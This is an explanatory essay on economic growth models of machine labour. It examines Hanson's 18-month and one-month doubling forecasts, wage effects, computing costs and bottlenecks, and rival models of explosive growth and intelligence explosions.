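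Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages may rise or fall, but they are much more confident that labour's share of income will shrink. Hanson's argument is likewise stronger for single tasks than for wages in general. In nearly all the models, software that does a whole task caps what people can earn by doing that task. For wages in general to fall to subsistence, the software must also do practically everything else, cost less to run than a person costs to feed, and keep getting cheaper relative to the goods that workers buy.

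### What prices and jobs can tell us so far

The cost of running AI is falling much faster than Hanson assumed. According to *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Epoch AI reports that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill falls thirteenfold each year. At that rate, the cost halves in a little over three months, whereas computer prices in Hanson's example halved every two years. A result that costs $100 today would cost about $8 in a year and 60 cents in two.

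Better software can lower the cap on wages even if chips never get cheaper. If it lets one chip run ten instances instead of one, the cost of each instance can fall to a tenth without reducing what the chip's owner earns.

However, a test result isn't a finished job. An employer who wants a usable contract has to pay for failed attempts and for someone to check the drafts. If an attempt costs *c*, checking it costs *r* and a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, then

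cost per completed task = (*c* + *r*)/*p*.

Suppose each attempt by software to produce a contract costs $2 in computing, half of the attempts succeed, and a lawyer on $120 an hour spends ten minutes checking each one. A usable contract then costs $44, including $40 for the lawyer's time. If the price of computing falls thirteenfold, the contract still costs about $40.30. If software could also do the checking for $2, the contract would cost $8, and further cuts in the price of computing would lower that cost in proportion. A price series for test results can't show how close any real job is to having its checking done this way.

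Wages and growth show little sign of the change yet. Trammell and Korinek, in a September 2025 revision, report that labour and capital still complement each other in the American economy, that growth isn't speeding up, and that any rise in capital's share of income is modest and easy to explain in other ways. They also cite a study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that found only modest productivity gains from language models. This is what one would expect if software mostly did parts of jobs. It is only weak evidence against a later collapse in wages, since in Korinek and Suh's model wages rise until machines can do most tasks.

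The first losses could also be uneven. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic, projects possible outcomes for 2030. In its most extreme scenario, output is 32 per cent higher and wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other occupations grow faster. Because wages would have risen without AI, pay in cognitive occupations may only stay flat. That is very far from subsistence, and an average over all workers might not show the loss.

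Young workers are a natural group to watch because employers often give beginners the simple, checkable tasks that software learns first. The experiments Trammell and Korinek list suggest that AI has narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger performers in programming, customer service, writing and legal analysis, but widened it in debating and in running a small business in a developing country. Where the gap narrows, a beginner with good software can do nearly as well as an experienced colleague. A firm might respond by hiring more beginners, or by relying on its experienced staff and the software instead.

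The predicted effects would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary slump in hiring using employment figures alone. Even a clear drop in jobs for young programmers or lawyers would not confirm Hanson's prediction, because experienced workers' pay could be rising at the same firms. Better evidence would come from a trade in which software does the entire job, including checking the work, and several suppliers compete. If the argument is right, pay in that trade should fall with the price of the software, and keep falling even as the trade sells more work than ever.

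## The growth model and its doubling time of 18 months

Wages fall in Hanson's 1998 model because machine workers multiply faster than output does. With the numbers Hanson chose, output doubles every 16 years while people do the work, and every 18 months once machines can replace them. Both figures come from one equation, derived from the production function and the investors' condition.

### From inputs to a growth rate

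The production function combines general technology *A* with labour *L*, other capital *K* and ordinary computers *M*, whose exponents are *α*, *β* and *γ*. In growth rates, for which Hanson writes ln′, it becomes

ln′*Y* = ln′*A* + *α* ln′*L* + *β* ln′*K* + *γ* ln′*M*.

Hanson sets the growth of technology and of the human population in advance. Investors determine how fast the other inputs grow:

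- Other capital grows as fast as output. Each unit earns *βY*/*K*, and investors keep adding units until this equals the interest rate. If the interest rate is constant, *K* has to keep pace with *Y*.
- Computers grow faster than output. Each one earns *γY*/*M*, which has to fall in step with the price of a computer, *P*. The number of computers therefore grows at the rate ln′*Y* − ln′*P*. Since prices are falling, ln′*P* is negative and subtracting it adds to the growth.

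As long as people do all the work, labour grows only as fast as the human population *H*. Substituting these rates into the first equation and collecting the *Y* terms gives

(1 − *β* − *γ*) ln′*Y* = ln′*A* + *α* ln′*H* − *γ* ln′*P*.

Once machine workers are worth building, investors treat them like any other computer. The supply of labour then also grows at the rate ln′*Y* − ln′*P*, and the growth of the human population stops mattering. Hanson covers both cases with a single formula:

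ln′*Y* = (ln′*A* + *α̃* ln′*H* − *γ̃* ln′*P*) / (1 − *β* − *γ̃*).

While people do the work, *α̃* equals *α* and *γ̃* equals *γ*. When machines can replace them, *α̃* drops to zero and *γ̃* rises to *α* + *γ*. This shifts labour's exponent from a slow-growing input to one that investors can buy at a falling price.

### Why growth rises tenfold

Hanson's exponents are 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. He assumes that the human population grows by 1.5 per cent a year and general technology by 1 per cent, and that computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of 34.7 per cent a year. The table shows the calculation in percentage points.

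| | People do the work | Machines can replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Better technology | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| More people | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.38 | 0 |
| Cheaper computers | 0.02 × 34.7 = 0.69 | 0.27 × 34.7 = 9.36 |
| Sum | 2.07 | 10.36 |
| Divided by 1 − *β* − *γ̃* | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Growth per year | 4.3% | 45% |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 18 months |

The sum grows fivefold because cheaper computers now lower the cost of labour as well as computing. The divisor, which accounts for reinvestment, also falls by half. Extra output pays for more capital, which produces more output. When reinvestment can also add workers, each one per cent of outside improvement raises output by 4.3 per cent instead of 2.1.

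The 45 per cent is a continuous rate, so output rises by 57 per cent over a year. The number of machine workers grows faster, doubling about every ten months.

If people keep some jobs, growth is slower. In Hanson's example of services that customers want only from another person, *α̃* drops to 0.05 instead of zero and the doubling time is 27 months. By the same formula, if people kept half of labour's original share, the economy would double about every four years. Growth would therefore speed up well before machines could do everything. When Hanson lets machines take over jobs one at a time, the changeover itself slows growth early on and speeds it up near the end.

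The exponents matter even more. When Hanson raises all of them by a fifth and lowers the growth of technology to keep the growth rate without machine labour unchanged, the doubling time with machine labour falls from 18 months to less than six. The change raises the sum of the exponents from 0.77 to 0.924, which reduces the divisor (one minus the sum) from 0.23 to 0.076. If he had raised them by 30 per cent, the sum would have passed one and steady growth would have been impossible. The forecast depends heavily on how much output rises when every input doubles, which is hard to measure in an economy where labour has never doubled on demand.

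### How much depends on cheaper computers

Most of the acceleration in this model comes from the continuing fall in computer prices, which provides more than nine-tenths of the sum in the right-hand column. Hanson doesn't report what would happen if prices stopped falling after machine workers had become affordable, but his formula implies that growth would be about 4.3 per cent a year with machine labour and 2.9 per cent without it. Replacing people would still raise growth by half, but the economy would take 16 years to double, as it does in Hanson's example before machines replace anyone.

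Only the second row of the next table is Hanson's. The others apply his formula to different rates of price decline.

| Time for computer prices to halve | Growth without machine labour | Growth with machine labour | Doubling time with machine labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 4.6% | 52% | 16 months |
| 2 years (Hanson) | 4.3% | 45% | 18 months |
| 2.5 years | 4.0% | 37% | 23 months |
| 5 years | 3.4% | 21% | 40 months |
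| Prices don't fall | 2.9% | 4.3% | 16 years |

Recent measurements are close to the two-year doubling time that Hanson assumed in 1998. Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar, adjusted for inflation, grew by about 49 per cent a year from the beginning of 2023 to the end of 2025. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years. The average weights each chip by how much customers spent on it, so it mostly reflects Nvidia's products. *Trends in GPU price performance*, an older study, put the doubling time at about 2.5 years for graphics processors in general and 2.07 years for the models that machine-learning researchers typically used. Hanson's assumption was a good guess for its time, but a three-year trend is weak evidence about whether the rate will hold for decades, as steady growth requires.

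These figures cover only the purchase of chips. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that such prices leave out electricity, cooling and infrastructure, as well as the gains from better software. In Hanson's fast economy, the number of machine workers grows about 2,900-fold in ten years. Unless the power used per worker fell sharply, the electricity supply would have to grow nearly as fast. If the supply fell behind, power would come to dominate the cost of a machine worker, and growth would move towards the bottom row of the table however cheap the chips became.

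Better software could shorten the doubling time. Hanson counts software with computers if its price falls the way hardware prices do, and lately the cost of using AI has fallen much faster than that. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell five- to tenfold a year. In Hanson's formula, a fall that fast would make the economy double every three to four months. This is hard to take seriously as a forecast, because part of the decline came from economic forces, such as competition between suppliers, that can't cut prices indefinitely, and because the cost of doing a whole job falls more slowly than the cost of reaching a given test score.

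Software can also slow growth if it stays expensive. In the last version of his model, Hanson splits machine labour into hardware and software, and only the hardware gets cheaper quickly. If half of what machine workers earn pays for software whose price doesn't fall, the economy grows about 26 per cent a year and doubles every 32 months. A trained system's software would stay expensive if employers had to keep paying for new training data and for adapting the system to each workplace.

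### What the model simplifies

Hanson assumes that factories build machines instantly and that nothing wears out. These seemingly generous assumptions matter less than one would expect. If machines wear out at a constant rate, investors buy fewer of them and output is lower, but the steady growth rate stays the same. A fixed delay in building them has a similar effect. But delays would matter a great deal during the changeover. At 45 per cent growth, a chip factory that took three years to build would open in an economy almost four times as large as when the factory was ordered.

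The formula also contains no saving rate, although building the new machines requires investment. If investors discount the future by 3 per cent a year and otherwise have the simple preferences in Hanson's example, investment, which in his model includes education, rises from about 31 per cent of output before machine workers arrive to about 73 per cent afterwards. People can still consume more each year because output grows so quickly. If investors were less willing to wait, interest rates would be higher and investment lower, but the long-run growth rate would not change.

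Other assumptions slow growth. Returns diminish even when all inputs grow together, whereas growth economists often assume constant or increasing returns. Technology also improves at the same pace however large the economy becomes. Hanson chose these assumptions to avoid the suspicion that a quirk of the model produced the dramatic result, and he thinks he probably underestimated the effects.

He relaxes the assumption about technology once, in a version with learning by doing. General technology improves with the total amount the economy has ever produced, raised to a power *φ*. Computers get cheaper with the total experience of using them, raised to a power *ψ*. Growth then becomes

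ln′*Y* = *α̃* ln′*H* / (1 − *β* − *φ* − *γ̃*/(1 − *ψ*)).

With *φ* at 0.23 and *ψ* at 0.89, this version reproduces the familiar doubling time of 16 years. If machines take over a small part of the work, so that *α̃* falls from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time drops to 13 months, whereas in the original model it falls only to 14 years. If *α̃* falls to 0.24, the divisor becomes negative, so there is no steady growth rate and growth keeps accelerating. At that point machines have taken over just 4 per cent of labour's share. These results are too sensitive to the third decimal place of one exponent to have much value as a forecast, but they do show that the steady 45 per cent growth depends on keeping technology separate from the economy that funds it.

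None of these equations refers to a brain. A machine worker is anything that can replace a person in production at a price that falls like the price of computers, and emulation is only one of the routes the paper mentions. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, nevertheless describes the model as one of emulations. He objects that it leaves out minds smarter than any human and the possibility that such minds could invent still smarter ones. He is right, because better minds could enter Hanson's equations only as faster technological progress or cheaper computers, and Hanson fixes both in advance. Later economists have mostly changed the parts of the model that Hanson held fixed.

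### Tasks that machines can't do

In Hanson's model, each kind of work receives a constant share of income, however cheap it becomes, so each halving of computer prices adds the same amount to growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, assume that tasks are harder to do without. When machines make some tasks cheap, spending shifts to the tasks that remain expensive, which slow the growth of the whole economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967.

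A simple case shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of work that go into all the tasks, an average that stays low if any sizeable group of tasks gets little work. Machines do a fraction *b* of the tasks in unlimited quantities, and people divide themselves among the rest. Output is then

1/(1 − *b*)²

times what it was when people did everything. Automating half the tasks quadruples output, and automating 90 per cent multiplies it by a hundred. After that, growth stops until machines learn something new, no matter how much cheaper they get. To sustain growth of 2 per cent a year, machines have to take over one per cent of the remaining tasks each year.

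In one of the simulations by Aghion and colleagues, the economy approaches complete automation without reaching it. Growth settles at around 2 per cent a year, and workers still receive about two-thirds of income for doing a shrinking share of the tasks. The history of computing supports this view. The fastest machine of 2016 performed about 10¹¹ times as many operations a second as the fastest of 1943, yet economic growth did not speed up. Power plants improved only modestly over the same period, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much better they can get.

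This is a serious objection to a forecast that depends on cheap computing, but it applies only while there are essential tasks that machines cannot do. If machines can do every task in the production of goods, Aghion and colleagues find that the growth rate itself rises exponentially as technology improves. The disagreement with Hanson is therefore largely about whether machines can do the last few per cent of jobs.

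Physical work may account for many of those jobs. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes Restrepo's account of scarce computing and adds physical tasks that need 10²¹ operations for every hour of human work. In its numerical example, machines take most of a century to replace people in those tasks. The example starts with only 10²² operations of AI computing per year for the whole world, while Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing alone at a thousand times that amount every day. The example's computing capacity also grows by just 22 per cent a year, and it has only 500,000 workers to replace. If computing instead started at OpenAI's level and doubled every ten months, replacing three billion workers would take about 17 years. Trammell and Korinek report that the total capacity of Nvidia's chips has grown at that rate. Physical tasks could still delay the acceleration, but the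 example is poor evidence for a delay of a century.

### Labour that money can buy

Davidson (2021) asks in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* whether world output could grow by more than 30 per cent a year before 2100. His main argument is about which inputs an economy can increase by producing more. Capital is one, and labour used to be another, because more food allowed more children to survive. Since about 1880, people in rich countries have responded to higher incomes by having fewer children. AI that could do any job more cheaply than a person would let an economy turn output into labour again. More output would pay for more AI workers, who would produce more ideas and more output.

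Hanson's formula already contains half of this loop, because output buys machine workers. Davidson adds the other half by letting those workers improve technology. A wide range of standard growth models then predict growth above 30 per cent. He thinks regulation, slow experiments, the extraction of materials or a few tasks that nobody can automate might hinder such growth, but still puts the probability that AI able to do every job would bring it at more than a third. He concedes that it is unlikely within about twenty years of his writing, because economic statistics show no sign of it.

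Erdil and Besiroglu show that even Hanson's half of the loop can be enough without any fall in hardware prices. They use exponents of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for capital, which add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles output. Technology doesn't improve at all. If the economy invests a fraction *s* of its output, growth exceeds 30 per cent a year when the cost of a digital worker is below

$150,000 × *s*^(10/7).

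At the suggested cost of $15,000, an investment rate of about 20 per cent is enough for the economy to double in 18 months, and many Western countries have saved that much. At $50,000, the same investment rate would give growth of about 13 per cent. Growth in this model depends on how high the price is, and doesn't require the price to keep falling.

At constant prices, the two models differ so much because they have different returns to scale. In Hanson's model, the exponents of the inputs investors can buy add up to 0.77, and the missing 0.23 acts like a fixed input that gets scarcer as the economy grows. Adding machine workers therefore brings diminishing returns unless they keep getting cheaper. In the other model, the exponents add up to 1, so the economy can keep copying its factories and workers together.

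Trammell and Korinek take a position in between. Following Hanson, they include a fixed factor such as land, but they set its share of income at 5 per cent because natural resources currently receive less than that. Long-run growth then equals the growth rate of technology divided by the fixed factor's share. If technology improves by one per cent a year, output grows by 20 per cent a year, compared with about 1.5 per cent when capital's share is a third and the population is constant. Again, this result doesn't require special progress in computers.

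Today's low resource share is a reason to think Hanson's 0.23 is too cautious, but the share could rise. If materials and energy are hard to replace, their owners will receive more of the economy's income as machines multiply, and models with little or no fixed input will overstate growth. Trammell and Korinek think such limits are far away, since people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Their argument is reasonable for the ultimate limit, but it doesn't cover how quickly people could build power stations.

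The division between labour and capital is also less clear in these models. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats artificial labour as a separate input that does the work of people but that savers can accumulate and own. As machines take over more tasks, people put a growing share of their savings into artificial labour.

### When machines also do the research

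Growth can become faster still if machines improve the technology they run on. In another model, Aghion and colleagues let machines do all the research while people still produce the goods. If past discoveries make new ones easier, income becomes infinite at a definite date. Nobody takes this literally. It means the model must break down before then. They also show that infinite income doesn't always require complete automation. If tasks have constant shares of income, as in Hanson's model, automating half of production and half of research can be enough. Jones has since marked a step in the published proof as wrong and credits Trammell with a correct one.

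Whether growth explodes depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that, in the American economy as a whole, a one per cent increase in research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32 per cent. Growth accelerates without limit if 0.32 and the combined exponent of the inputs that investors can buy add up to more than one. Hanson's combined exponent is 0.77, which brings the total to 1.09. So even with his cautious exponents, growth would not stay at a steady 45 per cent if machine workers also did research with the same returns. Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by growth above 30 per cent this century.

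Automating research alone has a smaller effect. With a similar estimate, Trammell and Korinek find that it would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. With Hanson's population growth of 1.5 per cent, that is a rise from 0.5 to 0.75 per cent a year. A burst of rapid progress could still come first. They calculate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers, if software were as efficient as the brain. During such a burst, the virtual researchers might also find out how to automate production.

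The average for the whole economy may be a poor guide to AI itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) models AI systems that make AI software more efficient. The amount of AI labour is the computing available, *C*, multiplied by the software's efficiency, *A*. Efficiency then improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* *C*^*λ* *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*),

where *δ* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra research effort helps, and *β*, which is not Hanson's exponent, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *λ* is larger than *β*, efficiency grows faster and faster even when nobody adds a single chip. Falling hardware prices, which produce most of the acceleration in Hanson's model, are then unnecessary.

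Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that *λ* is only a third of *β* for the economy as a whole, but larger than *β* for software efficiency and about five times *β* for semiconductors. These figures make an explosion in AI efficiency plausible. However, the estimates attribute all improvements in software and chips to researchers, including those due to discoveries in other fields and the growing amount of computing available for experiments, so they may overstate what virtual researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. More efficient software also isn't the same as more output, because someone still has to manufacture, transport and install whatever it designs.

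Data may also limit growth. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines learn new tasks from the data that economic activity produces. Growth is finite if only data or only capital accumulates, but it has no upper limit if both do, because more output generates more data, the data let machines do more tasks, and the extra machines raise output again. This resembles Hanson's learning by doing, except that experience extends what machines can do instead of just making them cheaper. It also means that the speed of automation depends on how much real work machines can observe, which a laboratory can't increase just by running more copies.

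## Where the forecast of doubling every month came from

Hanson's growth model gives a doubling time of 18 months, but in *The Age of Em* he assumes one month. Other figures in the book depend on that choice, including the emulations' typical speed of 1,000 times a person's. Hanson defends the one-month figure with two arguments that don't use the model's equations. He extrapolates from the changes in growth that came with farming and industry, and he estimates how quickly a factory could make a copy of itself.

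### Hunting, farming and industry

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) used 54 estimates of world output to divide two million years of economic history into growth modes, long periods in which output doubles at regular intervals. Nobody measured output for most of that time, so the economic historian Brad De Long had estimated it from population, assuming that consumption per person changed little while most people lived near subsistence. For the earliest period, Hanson replaced De Long's figures with newer estimates of about 10,000 human ancestors two million years ago and half a million in 750,000 BC.

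His 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum gives a simpler version. The population of hunters grew from about 10,000 to 4 million in two million years, doubling roughly every 250,000 years. Farming populations then doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Farming therefore sped up growth by a factor of about 250 (the rounded figures give nearly 280), and industry by a factor of 60.

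Hanson then supposes that the next change will be of similar size. Fifteen years is about 5,500 days. Dividing by 250 gives 22 days and dividing by 60 gives 91, so the economy would double every three weeks to three months. But the article starts from the same 15 years and gives "a week to a month".

### How the range became a week to a month

Hanson doesn't show the calculation in the article, but the paper suggests where the shorter times came from. It fits two models to the same data. The first adds together four modes that all grow at their own steady rates. The second has only three modes and combines each new one, *y*, with the older economy, *x*, as

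(*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*).

If *a* is one, this is ordinary addition. A larger *a* makes the change from one mode to the next more sudden, and an *a* close to zero makes it very gradual. The best fit has a sudden change to farming (*a* = 2.4) and a very gradual one to industry (*a* = 0.094).

| | Four modes, added | Three modes, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting doubles every | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
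| Farming doubles every | 860 years | 909 years |
| An unnamed mode from 1730 doubles every | 58 years | – |
| Industry doubles every | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next mode, if it resembles an earlier change | 3 weeks to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

In the three-mode model, industry has a doubling time of 6.3 years, even though the world economy was doubling about every 15. This is because the model treats the economy of 2000 as still partly a farming economy, with the old, slow mode holding back the new one. Dividing 6.3 years by 250 and by 60 gives 9 days and 38 days, close to a week and a month. Hanson may have reached his range this way, but that would mix the two models. The factor of 60 is right only if industry doubles every 15 years. If it doubles every 6.3 years, industry sped up growth about 144 times.

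Hanson may also have used other factors. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he says each growth mode was 150 to 300 times faster than the one before. Dividing a doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives 18 to 37 days, and dividing 6.3 years gives 8 to 15 days.

Hanson preferred the three-mode model, but evidence since then counts against its figure of 6.3 years. The model has industry overtaking the older economy in 2020, when the two modes have equal weight and world growth should be the average of their rates, or about 5.5 per cent a year. The same formula implies that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled, according to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Hanson's own test had already counted against the three-mode model. When he used only data from before 1900, it predicted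 22-fold growth in output by 2000 and the four-mode model predicted 35-fold, while the actual growth was 37-fold.

The choice of model matters because both fit the past about equally well, with average errors of 1.7 and 1.8 per cent, but one allows a doubling time of four years, longer than the 18 months in Hanson's growth model. Hanson's first public summary of the work, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), kept the wider range. He told a mailing list that the next growth mode might have a doubling time "between one month and four years".

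The same rule would have overestimated the last change in growth. Someone in 1700 who knew that farming had sped up growth about 250-fold, and expected the next change to do the same, would have predicted an economy that doubles every three and a half years. The actual doubling time was about 15 years, so the forecast would have been four times too fast. That is a fairly small error for a rule that involves factors of a hundred, but if the next change fell short by the same factor, a forecast doubling time of three weeks would become three months.

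Hanson's confidence varied. In May 2000 he wrote that it was hard to escape the conclusion that a dramatic change was likely within a century. In the final version that December, he wrote only that history "weakly suggests" it. The 2008 article opens by saying that he expects a discontinuity more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but he complained on his blog that this was too bold. His last draft had said that a discontinuity "may" follow and might be "just as dramatic".

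### Doubtful data and a rival curve

The early figures are weak. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, calls most data on growth before modern times "extremely unreliable". He found that the population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC in economist Michael Kremer's well-known 1993 paper seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. De Long used the same population estimates as Kremer, and Hanson used De Long's, so Hanson's account of early farming has the same weakness. Hanson relied on even fewer numbers for the hunters. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later blog post, he concedes that the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras is "pretty poor".

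Poor data affects the forecast less than one might expect. In the discussion of Garfinkel's findings, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that early farming populations might have doubled only every 2,000 years or so. If that were true of the whole farming era, farming and industry would each have sped up growth by a factor of about 130. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 15 years by 130 gives a new doubling time of about six weeks, which is within the range we calculated above. The more serious problem is that history may not contain separate growth modes at all.

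Christiano doubts that growth came in Hanson's three modes. He thinks it has sped up continuously, with a lot of random variation, and he argues that three modes fit the data since 1500 very badly even though that model has more adjustable numbers. Garfinkel was mainly criticising the continuous theory, and in the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* he calls Hanson's three modes the neatest alternative. But he thinks growth within each era was more likely a mess, with some rough upper limit. He also warns against relying on the exact shape of the curve after 1500, because those figures are partly guesswork and because the exchange of crops such as maize and potatoes between continents probably caused a one-off surge in population.

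Roodman worked out the continuous theory in detail. In its simplest form,

growth rate = *s* *Y*ᴮ,

where *Y* is world output and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, output grows at a steady percentage. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55 from data since 10,000 BC, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. An economy that followed this rule would reach infinite output on a definite date, and his median estimate is 2047. He doesn't take the infinity literally. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

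Roodman objects that Hanson's model has no theory behind it. Taken literally, it implies that farming and industry were already growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, but were too small to notice. Hanson did suggest that a new mode might be able to start only once the economy reaches a certain size or density. Roodman also points out that the rule doesn't stop after one more change. If the next mode doubled every two weeks and lasted for eight doublings, it would end after four months. Another 150-fold speed-up would then give a doubling time of about two hours. Hanson expected physical limits to end the series within a few decades, but the historical pattern gives no reason to think those limits would allow exactly one more step.

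Even within an era, growth may not proceed at a constant percentage rate. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

Hanson's extrapolation shows that very large changes in growth have happened, and that people living before them had no experience of anything similar. But it is based on only two earlier changes, or three if we count the growth of animal brains, which is too few to tell whether the doubling time would be two weeks or a year.

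### A printer that makes half its own parts

Hanson's other argument is about manufacturing. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes it in his Econlib review of *The Age of Em*. Engineers had built 3D printers that could print about half of their own components in three days. If the other half took just as long, a printer could copy itself in about a week. If it took ten times as long, the total would be 33 days. Hanson concludes that existing manufacturing technology could copy itself in a few weeks to a few months.

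The result depends on the half of its parts that the printer can't make. If those parts took a hundred times as long as the others, copying the printer would take about ten months. They probably include motors and electronics, which need much more elaborate factories than plastic parts do. Copying a printer also takes plastic, electricity, assembly work and a building, and all of these have to double for the economy to double.

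Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimated in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) how quickly robots could build more robots if AI systems controlled them as well as people control their own bodies. One of its estimates uses figures for American manufacturing as a whole. In 2022 the sector added value equal to about 48 per cent of its physical capital. If all of that value had gone into new factories and machines, the capital would have doubled in about two years. Printers that copy themselves in one to five weeks would double in number 20 to 100 times faster. Forethought shortens its estimate to a year or less, because automated factories could run day and night and AI management could raise output two- to fourfold.

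The other estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and is twice as productive as an average worker would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000 to build, it pays for itself in five months.

But today's price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory. If a factory's cost is normally spread over ten years of production, and the robots have to double in one year, each robot's price has to include about ten times as much of that cost. Building factories in weeks would also be extremely expensive. With these corrections, the estimated doubling time rises to one or two years, then falls to about a year if AI replaces the human planners and engineers whose pay is part of the robot's price. Forethought describes the work as a rough note,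 and a sentence in the appendix gives the time for the first doublings as "on the order of a few years" instead. For comparison, the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years.

Later doublings could be much faster. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings and the first doubling takes a year, the first three take a year each, the next three take six months each, the next three take three months each, and so on. After about five and a half years, there are roughly 4,000 times as many robots, and their number doubles in less than a month. If the growth rate instead doubles after every five doublings, reaching the same speed takes a little over nine years and requires about a million times as many robots.

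Forethought thinks the shortest possible doubling time might be days or weeks, because complex animals with brains can multiply that quickly. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. But an automated economy, unlike an animal population, would have to build chip factories, and Forethought warns that factories or infrastructure could hold everything else back if they improve more slowly than robots. Its estimates therefore support Hanson's one-month doubling time only as something an automated economy might reach after years of learning, and they suggest that the first doublings would take much longer.

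### Caplan's bottlenecks

Caplan, an economist at Hanson's university, called the monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He said that zoning rules, scarce natural resources and a lack of good locations could slow growth. So could any crucial job that emulations did badly, because people would have to do it at their usual pace. He wrote that he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate.

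Hanson replied that someone could have made the same argument before farming or before industry. Obstacles probably did delay both, but people eventually overcame them. He thought a city or nation would have a strong motive to remove the obstacles to emulations if doing so might quickly let it dominate the world. In his rejoinder on Econlib, Caplan answered that monthly doubling would mean overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", since larger and faster changes run into more of them. He could accept a one per cent chance that emulations would arrive within a century. But if they did, he thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance that the world economy would start doubling every month. He predicted that at least 95 per cent of empirical growth economists would agree with him.

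Hanson's reply works well against the claim that bottlenecks rule out any large change in growth. Caplan nearly makes that claim in a later Econlib summary, where he says the world economy will never double in a year, let alone a month. Yudkowsky asked in the comments which part of the infrastructure couldn't be doubled in a year with any amount of technology, and Caplan doesn't name one in his summary. Growth has sped up at least 60-fold twice before, so a probability of one in a million seems much too low for a third such change, given a technology that can replace all human labour.

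But the reply doesn't show that the economy would double every month. Farming and industry overcame their obstacles over many human generations, and a monthly doubling would leave almost no time to overcome new ones. For example, if energy use grew in step with output, it would reach Trammell and Korinek's distant limit, all the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface, after little more than twelve doublings. At one doubling a month, the economy would have about a year to cover the planet with solar panels or find another source. Hanson could accept this, because he expects the age of emulations to last only a year or two of calendar time. But builders would still have to add as much generating capacity each month as the world had accumulated up to then.

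One reader asked what such an economy would produce. Hanson answered that it would mostly produce what emulations need to subsist: computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication. These are all physical goods, so the growth he has in mind can't come mainly from better films or cheaper advice.

### The dates so far

Hanson had written about bottlenecks himself. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, argued that production needs land, materials, energy, specialised labour and regulatory approval, and that whichever improves most slowly limits the rest. He doubted that any single new technology could quickly bring very fast growth. He thought the combined effect of all new technologies might, through rising investment. With the essay's usual assumptions about people's preferences, total growth is

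*σ*(*p* − *n*) / (1 − *σ*),

where *p* is the rate at which people discount the future, about 3 per cent a year, and *n* is population growth, then 1.4 per cent. *σ* is the share of the world's capital that people use to make more capital, adjusted for returns that go to others and not to the investor. With *σ* at 68 per cent, Hanson's figure for 1995, growth is 3.4 per cent a year. At 90 per cent it would be about 14 per cent, and as *σ* approaches 100 per cent there is no limit.

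Hanson calculated that *σ* had risen from 13 per cent in 1750 to 34 per cent in 1825 and 50 per cent in 1905. On that trend, it gets close to 100 per cent around 2150. But he worked out these shares from growth rates, so the trend mostly reflects the speeding up of growth. The trend also seems to have stopped. Roodman's figures for 2000 to 2019, with population growing by about 1 per cent a year, give roughly 65 per cent.

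Past growth modes suggest widely different dates for the next change. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson counted nine doublings of the hunting economy, seven of the farming economy and ten so far of the industrial one, which makes the next change overdue. Animal brains doubled 16 times before humans appeared, and if industry lasts for as many doublings, the change comes around 2075. When Hanson used the hunting and farming eras to date the change in his three-mode model, he got 1976 and 1996, both already past when he revised the paper in 2000. He thought the method was better at predicting how fast the next mode would grow than when it would begin.

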